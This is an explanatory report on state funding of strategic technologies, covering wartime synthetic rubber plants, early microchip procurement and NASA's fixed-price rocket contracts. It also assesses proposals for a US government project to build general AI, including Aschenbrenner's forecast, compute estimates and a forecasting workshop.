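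Companies had doubted all along that demand for synthetic rubber would last, but their doubt did not bring in public money while Jones thought the danger remote. Public money came once the government's need became urgent. Urgency alone might not have been enough, since companies that expected lasting demand could have built the plants themselves, perhaps with tax relief. In 2026 AI investors are still willing to build ahead of demand, so at most one of the two conditions, government urgency, is met.

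The government owned nearly all of the 51 rubber plants, which cost about $700 million. It leased them to oil, chemical and rubber companies for a dollar a year, paid the running costs and bought the output. In *Synthetic Rubber* (1959), a study for a Senate subcommittee, the economist Robert Solo thought these terms removed the incentive to improve. A company that used its own process earned the same fee and royalty whether or not it developed the process further.

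| Year | Synthetic rubber output |
|---|---|
| 1941 | about 230 tons |
| 1943 | 217,235 tons |
| 1944 | 770,000 tons |
| 1945 | over 1 million tons |

The figures for 1941, 1944 and 1945 come from American Affairs, and the one for 1943 comes from Solo. The 1945 figure is probably the yearly rate at the end of the war, because Field puts total wartime output at only about 1.34 million long tons.

In 1943, the year that planners thought most critical, output was little more than a third of the 596,000 tons that a presidential committee had called for. Standard Oil's plan relied on new processes for making butadiene from petroleum, which competed with aviation fuel for equipment and raw materials. Plants that used alcohol, a simpler method, supplied more than four-fifths of the butadiene that year. Solo wrote that the government had bargained instead of planning, and he blamed officials for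 lacking the technical knowledge to question the companies' plan.

Field argues that the government could have avoided most of this expense by buying more natural rubber before the war. He estimates that a stockpile equal to the entire wartime output of synthetic rubber would have cost $780 million, including storage, compared with about $2.2 billion to build and run the plants. Field has the benefit of hindsight, and he assumes that the United States could have bought and shipped an extra 1.34 million tons, more than it imported from the whole world in 1941, at a time when ships were scarce.

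### Selling the plants

After the war, the need for synthetic rubber was less urgent, but its commercial prospects were still in doubt. In 1946 the government found buyers for four of its five plants making styrene, an ingredient with other commercial uses, but not for most of the core rubber plants, which it kept running through the Korean War. Congress passed a law to sell them in 1953, and the sale followed in 1955, by which time synthetic rubber had a growing commercial market.

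The commission that ran the sale reported that the price was about 99% of the plants' replacement cost, after allowing for age and obsolescence. Solo was not convinced that this was full value, because there was so little competition. Each of the plants that made general-purpose tyre rubber, except one, drew a single bid, from the company or companies already running it. Outsiders also faced patent claims, since the government had let operators build their own patented processes into its plants. Standard Oil alone listed 163 patents on butyl, a specialty rubber. Canada avoided the problem by turning its wartime rubber plant into a state-owned company, which competed successfully and paid dividends to the treasury.

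Other war factories sold more quickly, but not all at good prices. According to White, the government had sold property valued at about $2.1 billion by September 1947, most of it from the Defense Plant Corporation, though the sale prices could have been far lower. US Steel, which had built and run the Geneva steel works in Utah for the government, bought it in 1946 for $47.5 million, about 24% of its roughly $200 million cost. Few operators can have used their options to buy, since purchases under those options made up at most $500 million of the sales. With military orders gone, many plants were probably worth less than the option price.

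A state that leased out AI data centres on the same terms would have less to sell. The government could still sell its rubber plants more than a decade after building them, but AI servers generally last only about six years.

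## Microchips and rockets: the state as first customer

In the 1960s the US government helped create the microchip industry, mostly by buying its products. The companies raised most of their own capital and soon found larger customers. From 2006 NASA tried something similar with rockets, although it also paid part of the development cost.

### Who bought the first chips

A microchip, or integrated circuit, holds many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor material, usually silicon. In the late 1950s the American armed services wanted smaller and more reliable electronics, and each funded its own research. The Army alone spent $26 million on one approach. The design that succeeded came instead from two companies working without government money. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated an integrated circuit in September 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild worked out in 1959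 how to manufacture one in quantity.

The companies did know that the military could be a rich customer. In *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, the economist David Mowery (2011) compares the prospect of military contracts to a prize that led Texas Instruments to spend its own money on a product the military would want. The government also paid for pilot production lines for transistors in the 1950s and spent $32 million on integrated circuit research between 1959 and 1964. Its purchases from 1962 to 1964 came to about $54 million.

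Private buyers were sceptical at first. IBM, the largest computer maker, decided against integrated circuits for its new System/360 computers. In 1962 NASA announced that it would use them in the Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them to guide its Minuteman II nuclear missile. In *Anteing Up*, a RAND Corporation paper, Slomovic (1988) credits these two decisions with bringing the chips into large-scale production. Other customers followed quickly, according to her figures, most of which come from the economist John Tilton.

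| Year | Total US shipments | Bought by the federal government | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

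The government's purchases rose every year, but its share of the market fell because private demand grew much faster. *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999) reports that by 1978 the government's share was 10% of a $2.1 billion market. The paper uses a different data series, which puts the 1965 share at 55% instead of 72%, so private buyers may have overtaken the government a year or so before 1967.

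The state's purchases over the seven years totaled only $402 million, less than 2% of the cost of Apollo. In 1966 they were about 0.01% of GDP.

### Why orders made chips cheaper

According to the trade magazine EEJournal, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology laboratory that designed the Apollo computer paid $43.50 each for its first 100 Fairchild chips in February 1962 and $29.10 each in April. The Computer History Museum's *1962* reports that the Apollo computer programme used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, a total of $4 million to $6 million. That was a small part of government spending on chips in those years, so most of the money probably came from the military.

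Other customers soon paid far less. Electronics World (1965) put the average price of an integrated circuit at about $20 in 1963 and projected that it would reach $1 by 1970. A simple Fairchild logic chip already cost 99 cents in 1965.

Prices fell so fast partly because manufacturers learned by making chips. Early on, most of the chips on each slice of silicon were faulty, and companies found out how to waste fewer of them only by running the production line. Mowery cites Tilton's estimate that production costs for early semiconductor devices fell by 20% to 30% each time total output doubled. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase in output, would reduce the cost to:

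- 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the starting level, if each doubling saved 20%
- 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3% of the starting level, if each doubling saved 30%

The armed services and NASA bought microchips while they were still expensive. Their orders brought the price down, and computer makers, who cared more about price, then bought them too.

The military also set terms that kept suppliers competing. To avoid relying for a weapon's chips on one small company that could fail or deliver late, it required suppliers to arrange a "second source", another American company that could make an identical part. To comply, companies had to share designs and some manufacturing knowledge. The military was also willing to buy from newcomers. In 1959 new firms received only 22% of federal semiconductor research contracts but made 63% of the industry's sales. A 1956 antitrust settlement also helped newcomers by leading AT&T, whose laboratory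 had invented the transistor, to license its patents cheaply to anyone.

The industry would probably have grown without the state, but more slowly. Kilby's employer saw the commercial potential from the beginning, and computer makers accounted for 35% of sales by 1965. European companies were late to start making integrated circuits, and Langlois and Steinmueller attribute much of the gap between Europe and the United States to Europe's much lower military and computer demand. European governments tried to catch up by encouraging mergers, but the resulting "national champions" could not compete with the Americans. Japan's transistor makers, however, had done well in the 1950s with hardly any military orders, by selling to makers of portable radios. The state was a useful first customer for chips because nobody else yet wanted them at the early price.

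### When the state became a small customer

By the 1970s commercial chips were often better than the ones in weapons, partly because military purchasing was so slow. In 1980 the Department of Defense started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme to get advanced chips built for its own use. It planned to spend a little over $200 million in six years but spent nearly $900 million in ten.

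The Defense Department had much less bargaining power than in 1962. It wanted to restrict commercial use of the technology so that the Soviet Union could not copy it, but the chipmakers made most of their money from commercial sales. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices stayed out, partly because of the possible security restrictions, and Intel developed an advanced chip of its own. Companies that took part put in about $300 million of their own money, then objected to the limits. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with the AI developer Anthropic also began when the company would not accept its terms.

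Slomovic found that the programme's first chips met their technical targets, but by 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D, was getting them. The managers of other weapons programmes did not want to risk using new and expensive parts. Mowery, writing later, judged that the programme failed to meet its objectives.

In the 1980s American chipmakers were losing ground to Japanese rivals. The Pentagon's advisers feared that it would be left without a domestic supplier, and its own orders were by then too small to keep the industry healthy. Washington therefore began to subsidise the companies. Fourteen firms with more than 80% of American chipmaking capacity founded Sematech, a manufacturing research consortium, in 1987. The government paid half of Sematech's $200 million annual budget. Most of the public money came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to the Potomac Institute's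 *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The money was a grant rather than procurement, since it paid for research that would mostly improve commercial production.

Sematech's member companies had meant to share manufacturing know-how, but they were competitors and never really did. The consortium focused instead on helping chipmakers work with their equipment suppliers. This worked better, although members did not always buy the equipment they had helped to develop, and three left in 1991 and 1992.

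American market shares began to recover in the early 1990s. Federal funding for Sematech had ended by 1997. Whether Sematech caused the recovery is disputed. Mowery attributes much of it to the troubles of Japanese manufacturers and to the growth of South Korean and Taiwanese ones, which bought a lot of American equipment. A 1986 trade agreement had also restricted Japanese sales of memory chips. The best evidence in Sematech's favour is that its members kept paying for it after the public money stopped.

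### The federal share of research

American research as a whole went through the same change as chips, but more slowly. According to National Science Foundation statistics, the federal government funded about two-thirds of the country's research and development in 1964, when Apollo and the missile programmes were near their height. Business overtook it around 1980. By 2022 the federal share had fallen to about 18%, and business paid for roughly three-quarters.

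Business took the lead in research spending partly because the Cold War projects that had driven public spending were winding down. According to a statement in a US Senate hearing from the late 1970s, federal research spending had fallen by more than 16% in a decade, adjusted for inflation, largely because of cuts to defence and space. Total research spending fell by 27% relative to the size of the economy between 1964 and 1976. Business has kept the lead for more than 40 years, through defence build-ups in the 1980s and after 2001.

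The research totals cover everything from drugs to aircraft and leave out most of what companies spend on data centres. They still suggest that a government trying to overtake business in a particular technology would be working against a long trend.

### Buying a ride to the space station

After the Space Shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew, President George W. Bush decided to retire the Shuttle once NASA finished building the International Space Station. NASA would then need another way to get supplies and astronauts there. Bush told it to pursue commercial options, and in 2006 the agency offered companies a total of $500 million to develop cargo transport.

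NASA had usually developed spacecraft under cost-plus contracts like DuPont's for plutonium. Under these contracts, the government covers the company's costs, including overruns, adds a fee and owns the hardware. For cargo, NASA instead agreed on fixed payments in advance and made each one when the company reached a milestone, such as a successful test. The company had to supply the rest of the money and pay for any overruns, but it kept the vehicle and could also use it for other customers.

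SpaceX and Orbital (later Orbital ATK) completed the programme. NASA dropped a third company, Rocketplane Kistler, after giving it some early funding. In *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*, the NASA cost analyst Edgar Zapata worked out who had paid for what.

| | SpaceX | Orbital |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's payments for development | $396 million | $350 million |
| State of Virginia's contribution | none | $75 million |
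| Company's own investment | $454 million | $590 million |
| NASA's share of development | 47% | 34% |
| Price of each cargo flight under 2008 contracts | $133 million | $238 million |
| Cost to NASA per kilogram delivered, in 2017 dollars | about $89,000 | about $135,000 |

The milestone payments were closer to a grant than to procurement, because NASA received no shares or repayment. The cargo flights that followed were ordinary procurement. Delivering a kilogram on the Shuttle had cost about $272,000, two to three times as much as on the new flights. Zapata's figures for the new flights leave out the development money but include the two lost cargo missions, one by each company, for which NASA still had to pay nearly the full price.

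NASA later used fixed-price contracts to transport astronauts. In 2014 it awarded Boeing up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX up to $2.6 billion to finish their spacecraft and fly crews to the station. SpaceX first carried astronauts in 2020. Boeing's first crewed test, in 2024, had thruster problems, and NASA brought the capsule home empty. Boeing has absorbed large losses because the price was fixed. NASA could keep sending crews with SpaceX, since it had paid for two suppliers.

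### What Falcon 9 would have cost

SpaceX built its Falcon 9 rocket partly to carry this cargo. The company reported spending about $300 million to develop the rocket, plus $90 million on the smaller Falcon 1, which contributed some of the technology. NASA verified both figures. Its *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) uses a standard cost model to estimate what the same rocket would have cost under NASA's own methods.

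| | Cost of developing Falcon 9 |
|---|---|
| First estimate, traditional NASA approach | $3,977 million |
| First estimate, more commercial approach | $1,695 million |
| Revised estimate, cost-plus contract | $1,383 million |
| Revised estimate, fixed-price contract | $443 million |
| SpaceX's actual cost, including Falcon 1 | $390 million |

NASA's revised cost-plus estimate is about three and a half times the actual cost. Zapata concluded that the new approach was about ten times cheaper, but that overstates the savings because it compares the actual cost with NASA's first estimate. NASA revised that estimate after its staff visited SpaceX and found some of their inputs were wrong. For example, they had not known how much hardware SpaceX was reusing from Falcon 1 or buying off the shelf.

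Even that gap is partly a matter of what NASA counted. The cost-plus estimate includes about $483 million for the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for unexpected problems, which the fixed-price estimate leaves out. Without these items, the cost-plus version is about twice as expensive:

- ($1,383 million − $483 million) ÷ $443 million ≈ 2.0

The rest of the difference comes from NASA's assumptions about how each kind of project would run. The model assumed that a cost-plus project would have more oversight, a less efficient team, changing requirements and funding that Congress decided every year, while a fixed-price project would have stable requirements and a fixed commitment of money. Some of the saving therefore came from NASA deciding what it wanted and then leaving the company alone, which would be harder in a field where the goal changes every few months.

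NASA did not study why SpaceX's actual costs were so low. SpaceX pointed to its small workforce, few layers of management and practice of making most parts in-house. It estimated that each dollar paid to a subcontractor cost it $3 to $5. A fixed price does not automatically lead to such low costs, since Boeing had a fixed price too. The safest conclusion is that NASA saved at least half the cost of the rocket, and that it found an unusually efficient supplier because its contract was open to new companies.

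### One bidder

SpaceX's arrival also put pressure on United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin that had dominated American government launches. In 2017 United Launch Alliance cut the price of its Atlas V rocket by about a third, according to Fortune (2017). The Department of Defense's *NSSL SAR* (2021), a report to Congress on the military's launch programme, estimated the programme's lifetime cost at $28 billion less than in 2013. The savings began with a 2013 bulk order, so competition can explain only part of them, but the report says the competitive contracts added to them.

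The government has remained a very large customer. Since 2008 the Pentagon and NASA have committed more than $48 billion to the two companies for launches and related work, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. That is roughly 60 times what NASA spent developing the cargo vehicles.

More recently, the competition has weakened. United Launch Alliance has retired its older rockets or sold all their remaining flights, and it has struggled to get their replacement, Vulcan, flying regularly. SpaceX has often been the only company able to bid for NASA's science launches. Space Explored's *SpaceX's market dominance has failed to save NASA money* (2025), citing the news site Ars Technica, reports that NASA paid an average of $103 million a launch in the 1990s and about $205 million after Boeing and Lockheed merged their launch businesses. NASA has paid SpaceX an average of $106 million over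 the past decade, which is about half the merged company's price but no less than NASA paid in the 1990s, when two companies were competing.

The government could get good chips and cheap rockets just by buying them while several suppliers wanted its money and accepted its conditions. Chipmakers stopped needing government orders around 1980, and the Pentagon moved from buying to subsidy. Rocket makers stopped competing hard for some government orders in the 2020s.

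Frontier AI still has several competing suppliers, but the US government is already a small customer. The Pentagon requested $6.8 billion for fiscal 2027 to fit AI into its weapons and other systems, about 1% of what the four hyperscalers plan to invest in 2026. The government can buy good AI at prices that private demand has already brought down, much as it could buy commercial chips in the 1980s. It will find it harder to insist on a second source, special security rules or priority access to new models, because the companies can afford to lose its business.

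## The proposal for a US government project to build general AI

Some people want the US government, now a small customer for frontier AI, to take charge of building it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all intellectual work, and superintelligence, AI much smarter than people. His main claim was a forecast that there would be a government project whether or not anyone wanted one.

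### How Aschenbrenner expected it to happen

Aschenbrenner's argument began with a forecast of rapid progress. He expected AI to solve problems better than people with doctorates by about 2025 or 2026. By 2027 or 2028, he expected models trained on chip clusters costing over $100 billion to start automating software engineering. He also expected frightening demonstrations along the way, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon or hacking critical systems on its own.

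These would convince officials that AI was a decisive military technology. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a few months could settle a war, and that the entire US arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. He expected the mood in Washington to turn "somber" around 2026 or 2027. He thought it fairly likely that a major part of the final trigger would be the discovery that Chinese spies had penetrated American AI companies.

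The government would then bring the leading companies together. Aschenbrenner expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and did not think literal nationalisation was necessary. The arrangement would perhaps be a joint venture of the government, the cloud companies and the AI developers, which the developers would join more or less "voluntarily". Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the project would be under way by some point between late 2026 and 2028.

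He gave several reasons for not leaving companies in charge, none of them a shortage of private money. He thought the risk of theft was almost reason enough on its own. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, has the model, and he doubted that a private company could protect them from a determined Chinese effort without government vetting, monitoring and physical security. He also thought that no chief executive should command what might be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that companies racing one another might not slow down when safety required it.

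Aschenbrenner did not expect the government to act early or well. He pointed out that the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for the research that led to the atomic bomb, and waited months for it. He expected a later rush like the one in the Covid-19 pandemic, when Congress went from doing almost nothing to appropriating more than 10% of GDP within a few weeks.

By December 2026 the government was well behind his timetable. The Pentagon had asked for $46 billion for its own computing, Congress had not approved it, and the leading developers were still separate, competing companies. His window runs to 2028, so this does not refute him, but Congress would now have to approve the trillions of dollars the project would need.

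### The commission's recommendation

The proposal won official backing in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The report defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every area of thinking and would outperform the sharpest human minds at every task. This was the first of its 32 recommendations, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China.

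The commission proposed that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the money to pay for them. It also proposed that the secretary of defense give AI-related goods a "DX rating", the highest priority an order can have under the Defense Production Act.

Neither the contracts nor the DX rating would make the state an owner. The contracts would be procurement, or something between procurement and state investment if the government carried part of the risk. The DX rating would cost almost nothing. The commission invoked the urgency of the Manhattan Project without proposing state ownership, and it gave no budget.

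The comparison still caught on. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*.

### What $244 billion a year would buy

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated what an AI project started by the US government could build if it pooled private companies' compute and spent about as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They did not recommend such a project or predict that it would happen. They used NASA's peak share, which came to $244 billion a year at 2025 GDP, and assumed that the spending would last three years.

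Berg and Ho then converted the money into computation, measured in floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as one multiplication. They assumed that 80% of the money would go on hardware. Based on Nvidia's H100 chip, a dollar would buy 22 billion operations per second at first, and 30% more each year. They doubled the result because the chips run twice as fast on less precise numbers, then multiplied it by 0.4 because chips in training reach only part of their theoretical speed. The training run would last 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.

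- Hardware over three years, at first-year prices: $244 billion × 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) ≈ $779 billion
- Theoretical speed: $779 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations per second
- Speed in training: 1.7 × 10²² × 2 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²² operations per second
- Whole run: 1.4 × 10²² × 8.64 million ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so this run would be nearly 6,000 times as large. Berg and Ho's headline figure is 10,000 times because they settled on a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, which is between this estimate and a second one of 3 × 10²⁹.

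The second estimate is more relevant to who pays. Berg and Ho extended the trend in Nvidia's sales and estimated that American companies would buy an average of about $230 billion of hardware a year without the project, almost the same as the imagined state budget. Even in 2025, their project did not depend on the government finding money that companies lacked. Much of the gain came from using everyone's chips on one model.

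They then checked whether there would be enough electricity. The second estimate implied the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips. An eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, and cooling and other overheads add about 10%. Berg and Ho again multiplied by 0.4 for utilisation:

- 27 million ÷ 8 × 10.2 kilowatts × 1.1 × 0.4 ≈ 15 gigawatts

Berg and Ho assumed that newer chips would use energy 40% more efficiently each year, which reduced the project's power requirement to 7.4 gigawatts, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. Power companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, so Berg and Ho thought the project could get enough power.

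The power estimate may be too low. Chips that reach only 40% of their theoretical speed can still draw most of their rated power, so the 0.4 factor may not belong in the estimate. Without it, the requirement would be about 18.5 gigawatts, and the planned gas plants would cover less than half of that.

Berg and Ho had other doubts about their result. A war over Taiwan might prompt such a project and also cut off the supply of chips. Buying on this scale could push prices up. Developers also need time for intermediate experiments before they risk a very large run, and more money cannot shorten all of these experiments.

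### Private companies already spend three times as much

The four hyperscalers' $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026 is about three times Berg and Ho's yearly sum and roughly equals the whole three-year budget of $732 billion. In the third quarter, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. SpaceX, a newer entrant, may pass the yearly sum by itself. It plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, up from $88.1 billion of total investment in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting.

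Berg and Ho's method gives a rough idea of what the hyperscalers' money could do if it all went into one project. Suppose that 65% of it goes on servers and networking, as at Google, and that hardware has improved by 30% since 2025. A 100-day run on one year's purchases would come to:

- $730 billion × 0.65 × 1.3 × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 9 × 10²⁸ operations

That is about three-quarters of what the state project would have managed with three years of purchases. This figure is probably an upper limit, since not all of the companies' spending is for AI. Some of the increase also reflects higher prices rather than more chips. IBTimes Australia reported that Meta gave "expectations for higher component pricing" as a reason for raising its forecast earlier in 2026.

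### What a state project would still add

The companies do not pool their compute. Berg and Ho estimated in 2025 that consolidating American resources would give the largest project four to five times as much compute as it would otherwise have. The compute used for the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so pooling would give a one-time gain of a little more than a year of progress. The same chips also run AI services for businesses and consumers, so a project that took most of them for 100 days would interrupt those services or force the companies to ration them.

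Secrecy is harder for companies to achieve by themselves. A government can investigate employees' backgrounds, share intelligence about foreign spies and guard a site with soldiers. These measures might protect the model weights and research ideas even if the project was too large to hide. But tight security would shrink the pool of talent, because AI companies employ many foreign nationals who might not get clearance. The government can also vet employees without owning the company, as it does at Lockheed Martin and Boeing, private companies that design secret weapons.

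The government's legal authority could help the project most in securing power. Berg and Ho estimate that the gas plants would cost about $8 billion, a small part of the project's budget. The obstacle is time, since power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have typically taken about five years to build. The government could use the Defense Production Act to move an AI project to the front of the queue for turbines and other equipment, or to requisition power from existing plants. Requisitioning enough to bring the large data centre sites at Abilene, Texas, and Homer City, Pennsylvania, up to 7.4 gigawatts each would use about 2% of Texas's generating capacity and 6% of Pennsylvania's.

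A government could do most of this without paying for the compute, so private investors might continue to provide nearly all the money for a state project.

### A forecast of 34%

In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways and Delaney tried to estimate the probability of a government project. They needed a recognisable milestone, and chose an AI system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms. In principle, judges could test this by comparing the results of teams working for ten weeks without any AI from after 2022 with those of teams working for one week with the new system, without knowing which teams had used it.

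They also required that in a government-led project, the government decide when training started and stopped and acquire the finished model. A law forcing a company to hand over a copy after training would not count, nor would an unused presidential power to halt training. The question was how likely it is that a government-led project builds and acquires such a system, if the first one is developed in the United States by the end of 2035.

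Eleven people took part in a three-hour online workshop. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy, with experience at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and a national laboratory. Each made a private estimate and explained it. They then saw one another's estimates under pseudonyms, looked at data on past technologies, discussed their disagreements and gave a final estimate. The method does not require a consensus, so the organisers averaged the final estimates.

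The average probability was 34%, with forecasters averaging 28% and policy experts 40%. The average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. Each participant chose the range that they were 90% sure would contain the probability an ideal forecaster would give with all the available information.

Data on past technologies suggested a higher chance. Anderson-Samways and Delaney sorted 35 American innovations into five groups and counted how many the government led. The share was 23% for earlier AI breakthroughs, 40% for technologies with uses across the economy, 57% for those with both civilian and harmful uses, 63% for ambitious scientific projects, and 78% for projects that cost more than 0.1% of GDP. Weighting the five groups equally gave a 59% chance of a government-led project. Eight of the 11 participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, but most changes were small.

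The participants were probably right not to rely on the group of costly projects, which raises the estimate most. Using it assumes that only governments can afford such projects, but the hyperscalers alone are spending about 2.2% of GDP in 2026, more than 20 times the group's threshold.

Participants also divided the 34% among five kinds of project:

| Kind of project | Probability | A reason for | A reason against |
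|---|---|---|---|
| The government leads a consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% | It would not have to pick a winner | Rival companies may work together badly |
| One company builds the system under a voluntary contract | 9% | The company wants to build it anyway and would gain funding and legal protection | The government would have to pick a winner |
| A government laboratory builds it from the start | 4% | The government could ban private work and hire the researchers | Government laboratories are far behind in compute and talent |
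| The government nationalises a company partway through | 4% | A sudden disaster could call for quick action | Employees might resign in protest |
| The government legally compels a company to build it | 3% | A military rival might get ahead | Companies are already trying to build it |

Projects run through a consortium or a willing contractor account for 23 of the 34 percentage points, and the two kinds of project that would definitely put the work in a government laboratory account for eight. One participant pointed out that a consortium might need only coordination, and no government money. The 34% is therefore an estimate of the chance that the state takes control, and the chance that it also pays most of the cost must be lower.

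Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would run a government-led project, and a 54% chance that a civilian body such as the Department of Energy would.

The 34% estimate is based on only eleven opinions, and Anderson-Samways and Delaney warned that the true uncertainty could be even wider than the interval. They also noted that the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 13% chance to a similar outcome. The estimate's strict definition excludes cases where the government acquires a system after a company has built it. Three participants thought this was more likely, once officials understood the system's importance.

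### Weapon or raw material

Many readers objected most to Aschenbrenner's claim that a government project was inevitable. Electricity is also essential to military power, because every tank and missile factory depends on it, yet the United States never ran a Manhattan Project for it. The government left most generation to private companies and kept secret only the final steps of turning ordinary inputs into weapons. Jet engines and microchips followed much the same pattern. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the government controls almost the whole process of making them.

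On this view, the result depends on whether an advanced AI model is militarily useful by itself. If a model becomes useful to an army only when combined with secret data, equipment and plans, the government can protect those and buy the model like any other customer. If the model alone can design weapons or break into an enemy's networks, anyone who steals the weights has most of the military capability, so the government has a strong reason to tightly restrict access to the model itself. Aschenbrenner assumed the second case. Neither possibility is certain, and the answer could differ between military uses.

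The forecast also has a timing problem. Four workshop participants thought advanced AI might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government could set up a project. By then the knowledge and chips needed to repeat the work might also be widespread, so seizing the first developer would bring only a short lead. Aschenbrenner accepted that officials would probably be late but thought they would step in anyway. They could do so quickly and quietly, for example by offering a company protection against spies in return for a say in its decisions.

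Aschenbrenner wanted government control so that a single chief executive would not hold so much power, but moving AI into a military chain of command could replace one powerful individual with another. In the American nuclear system, the president alone can order a launch. War on the Rocks notes that members of Congress have tried to limit that power and that polls show most Americans are uncomfortable with it. Aschenbrenner's best reply is that a president faces more constraints than most chief executives do, from elections, courts and Congress, though these checks might not work well in a secret programme that changes from week to week.

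### Control without ownership

The main alternative to Aschenbrenner's forecast is soft nationalisation, in which the US government gains more and more control over AI companies through contracts, rules and legal powers, without owning them. Analysts who expect this think the government will use the weakest measure that solves its immediate problem and add stronger ones as its worries grow.

The government could begin by placing permanent officials inside AI companies, as the nuclear regulator does at power plants. Later it might require security clearances for researchers, approve large training runs in advance or decide who may use the most advanced chips. Beyond that, it could demand seats on company boards or a special share that lets it veto major decisions. Full ownership would be a last resort, and might apply only to one small company with an especially dangerous product, such as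 a biotechnology start-up whose AI could design viruses.

There are good reasons to expect this kind of gradual control. American officials tend to credit competition between companies for the country's lead, so they would be reluctant to merge its best developers. Buying the companies would be expensive and lead to years of legal disputes. If inspections and security rules kept the technology out of Chinese hands, the government would have much less reason to take over. It has also begun to use legal powers against an AI company without buying any part of it, most notably in its dispute with Anthropic.

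Aschenbrenner's position resembles soft nationalisation in that he also expected contractors and joint ventures. The main difference is that he forecast the companies merging into one effort with huge public funding, whereas under soft nationalisation several developers keep competing under tighter rules.

The idea of soft nationalisation can also be too broad. Some of its measures, such as reporting requirements or safety inspections, are ordinary regulation that drug companies and banks have faced for decades without being called nationalised. It is more useful to ask, as the workshop did, whether the government decides when a company may train a model and what happens to the finished product. By that test, a company would remain in charge if officials routinely granted its licence, but might not if the licence came with detailed instructions on what to build.

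Soft nationalisation would leave the balance of spending almost unchanged, because the companies would pay for compliance as well as for the data centres.

### An industry too large to take over

Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the US government started the atomic bomb project and understood the science. By contrast, it would have to take over frontier AI from private owners. Several companies lead the field and together employ tens of thousands of people, and private investors have put in more than $1 trillion. Google and Meta have also tied their AI work closely to the products that earn their money, so the government could not easily take over their AI laboratories without damaging the rest of each company.

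Supporters of a project might reply that it would not need the whole industry. Aschenbrenner expected rising costs to leave only two or three leading developers, and he put the core research team at a few hundred people. The Manhattan Project also drew on many companies and universities without owning them. But those few hundred researchers would need the chips, data centres and engineers that the companies now have. If the government forced a merger, it might get the buildings but not the staff, because researchers could refuse to move.

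Congress could outspend private investors on AI if it feared losing an AI race as much as it feared Covid-19. Aschenbrenner recalled the US spending roughly 10 per cent of GDP during the pandemic. The same share of 2026 GDP would be about $3.3 trillion, enough to cover the four hyperscalers' spending for more than four years at the 2026 rate. But the money would take far longer to spend than pandemic relief, which can be sent out in weeks. Power plants and chip factories take years to build, and private companies have already ordered much of what is available.

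Political support is also uncertain. Three workshop participants thought that neither the public nor business lobbyists would accept nationalisation. Some people on the left do want it, including the journalist Spencer Ackerman, whose *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) called for the state to take the AI companies without bailing out their owners. Ackerman described the industry as dangerous and said it was embedding itself in the security state, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted to bring it closer to the security agencies. People with such different aims might agree that the state should take control but disagree on almost everything after that. Ackerman said he hoped to expand the left's ambitions, which suggests that few politicians support the idea yet.

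### Who could pay for training

Training costs may keep rising, and a state project is only one way to meet them. *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, sets out a framework of possible futures according to who pays to train foundation models, the large models that people adapt to many tasks. The framework is meant to help governments and companies judge when each source of money would be appropriate.

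Some people believe that AI could bring enormous gains in productivity and well-being, and large advantages to whoever succeeds first, if governments coordinate national and global resources behind it. Others think private companies may well be able to fund it themselves, and so far companies have raised the amounts needed.

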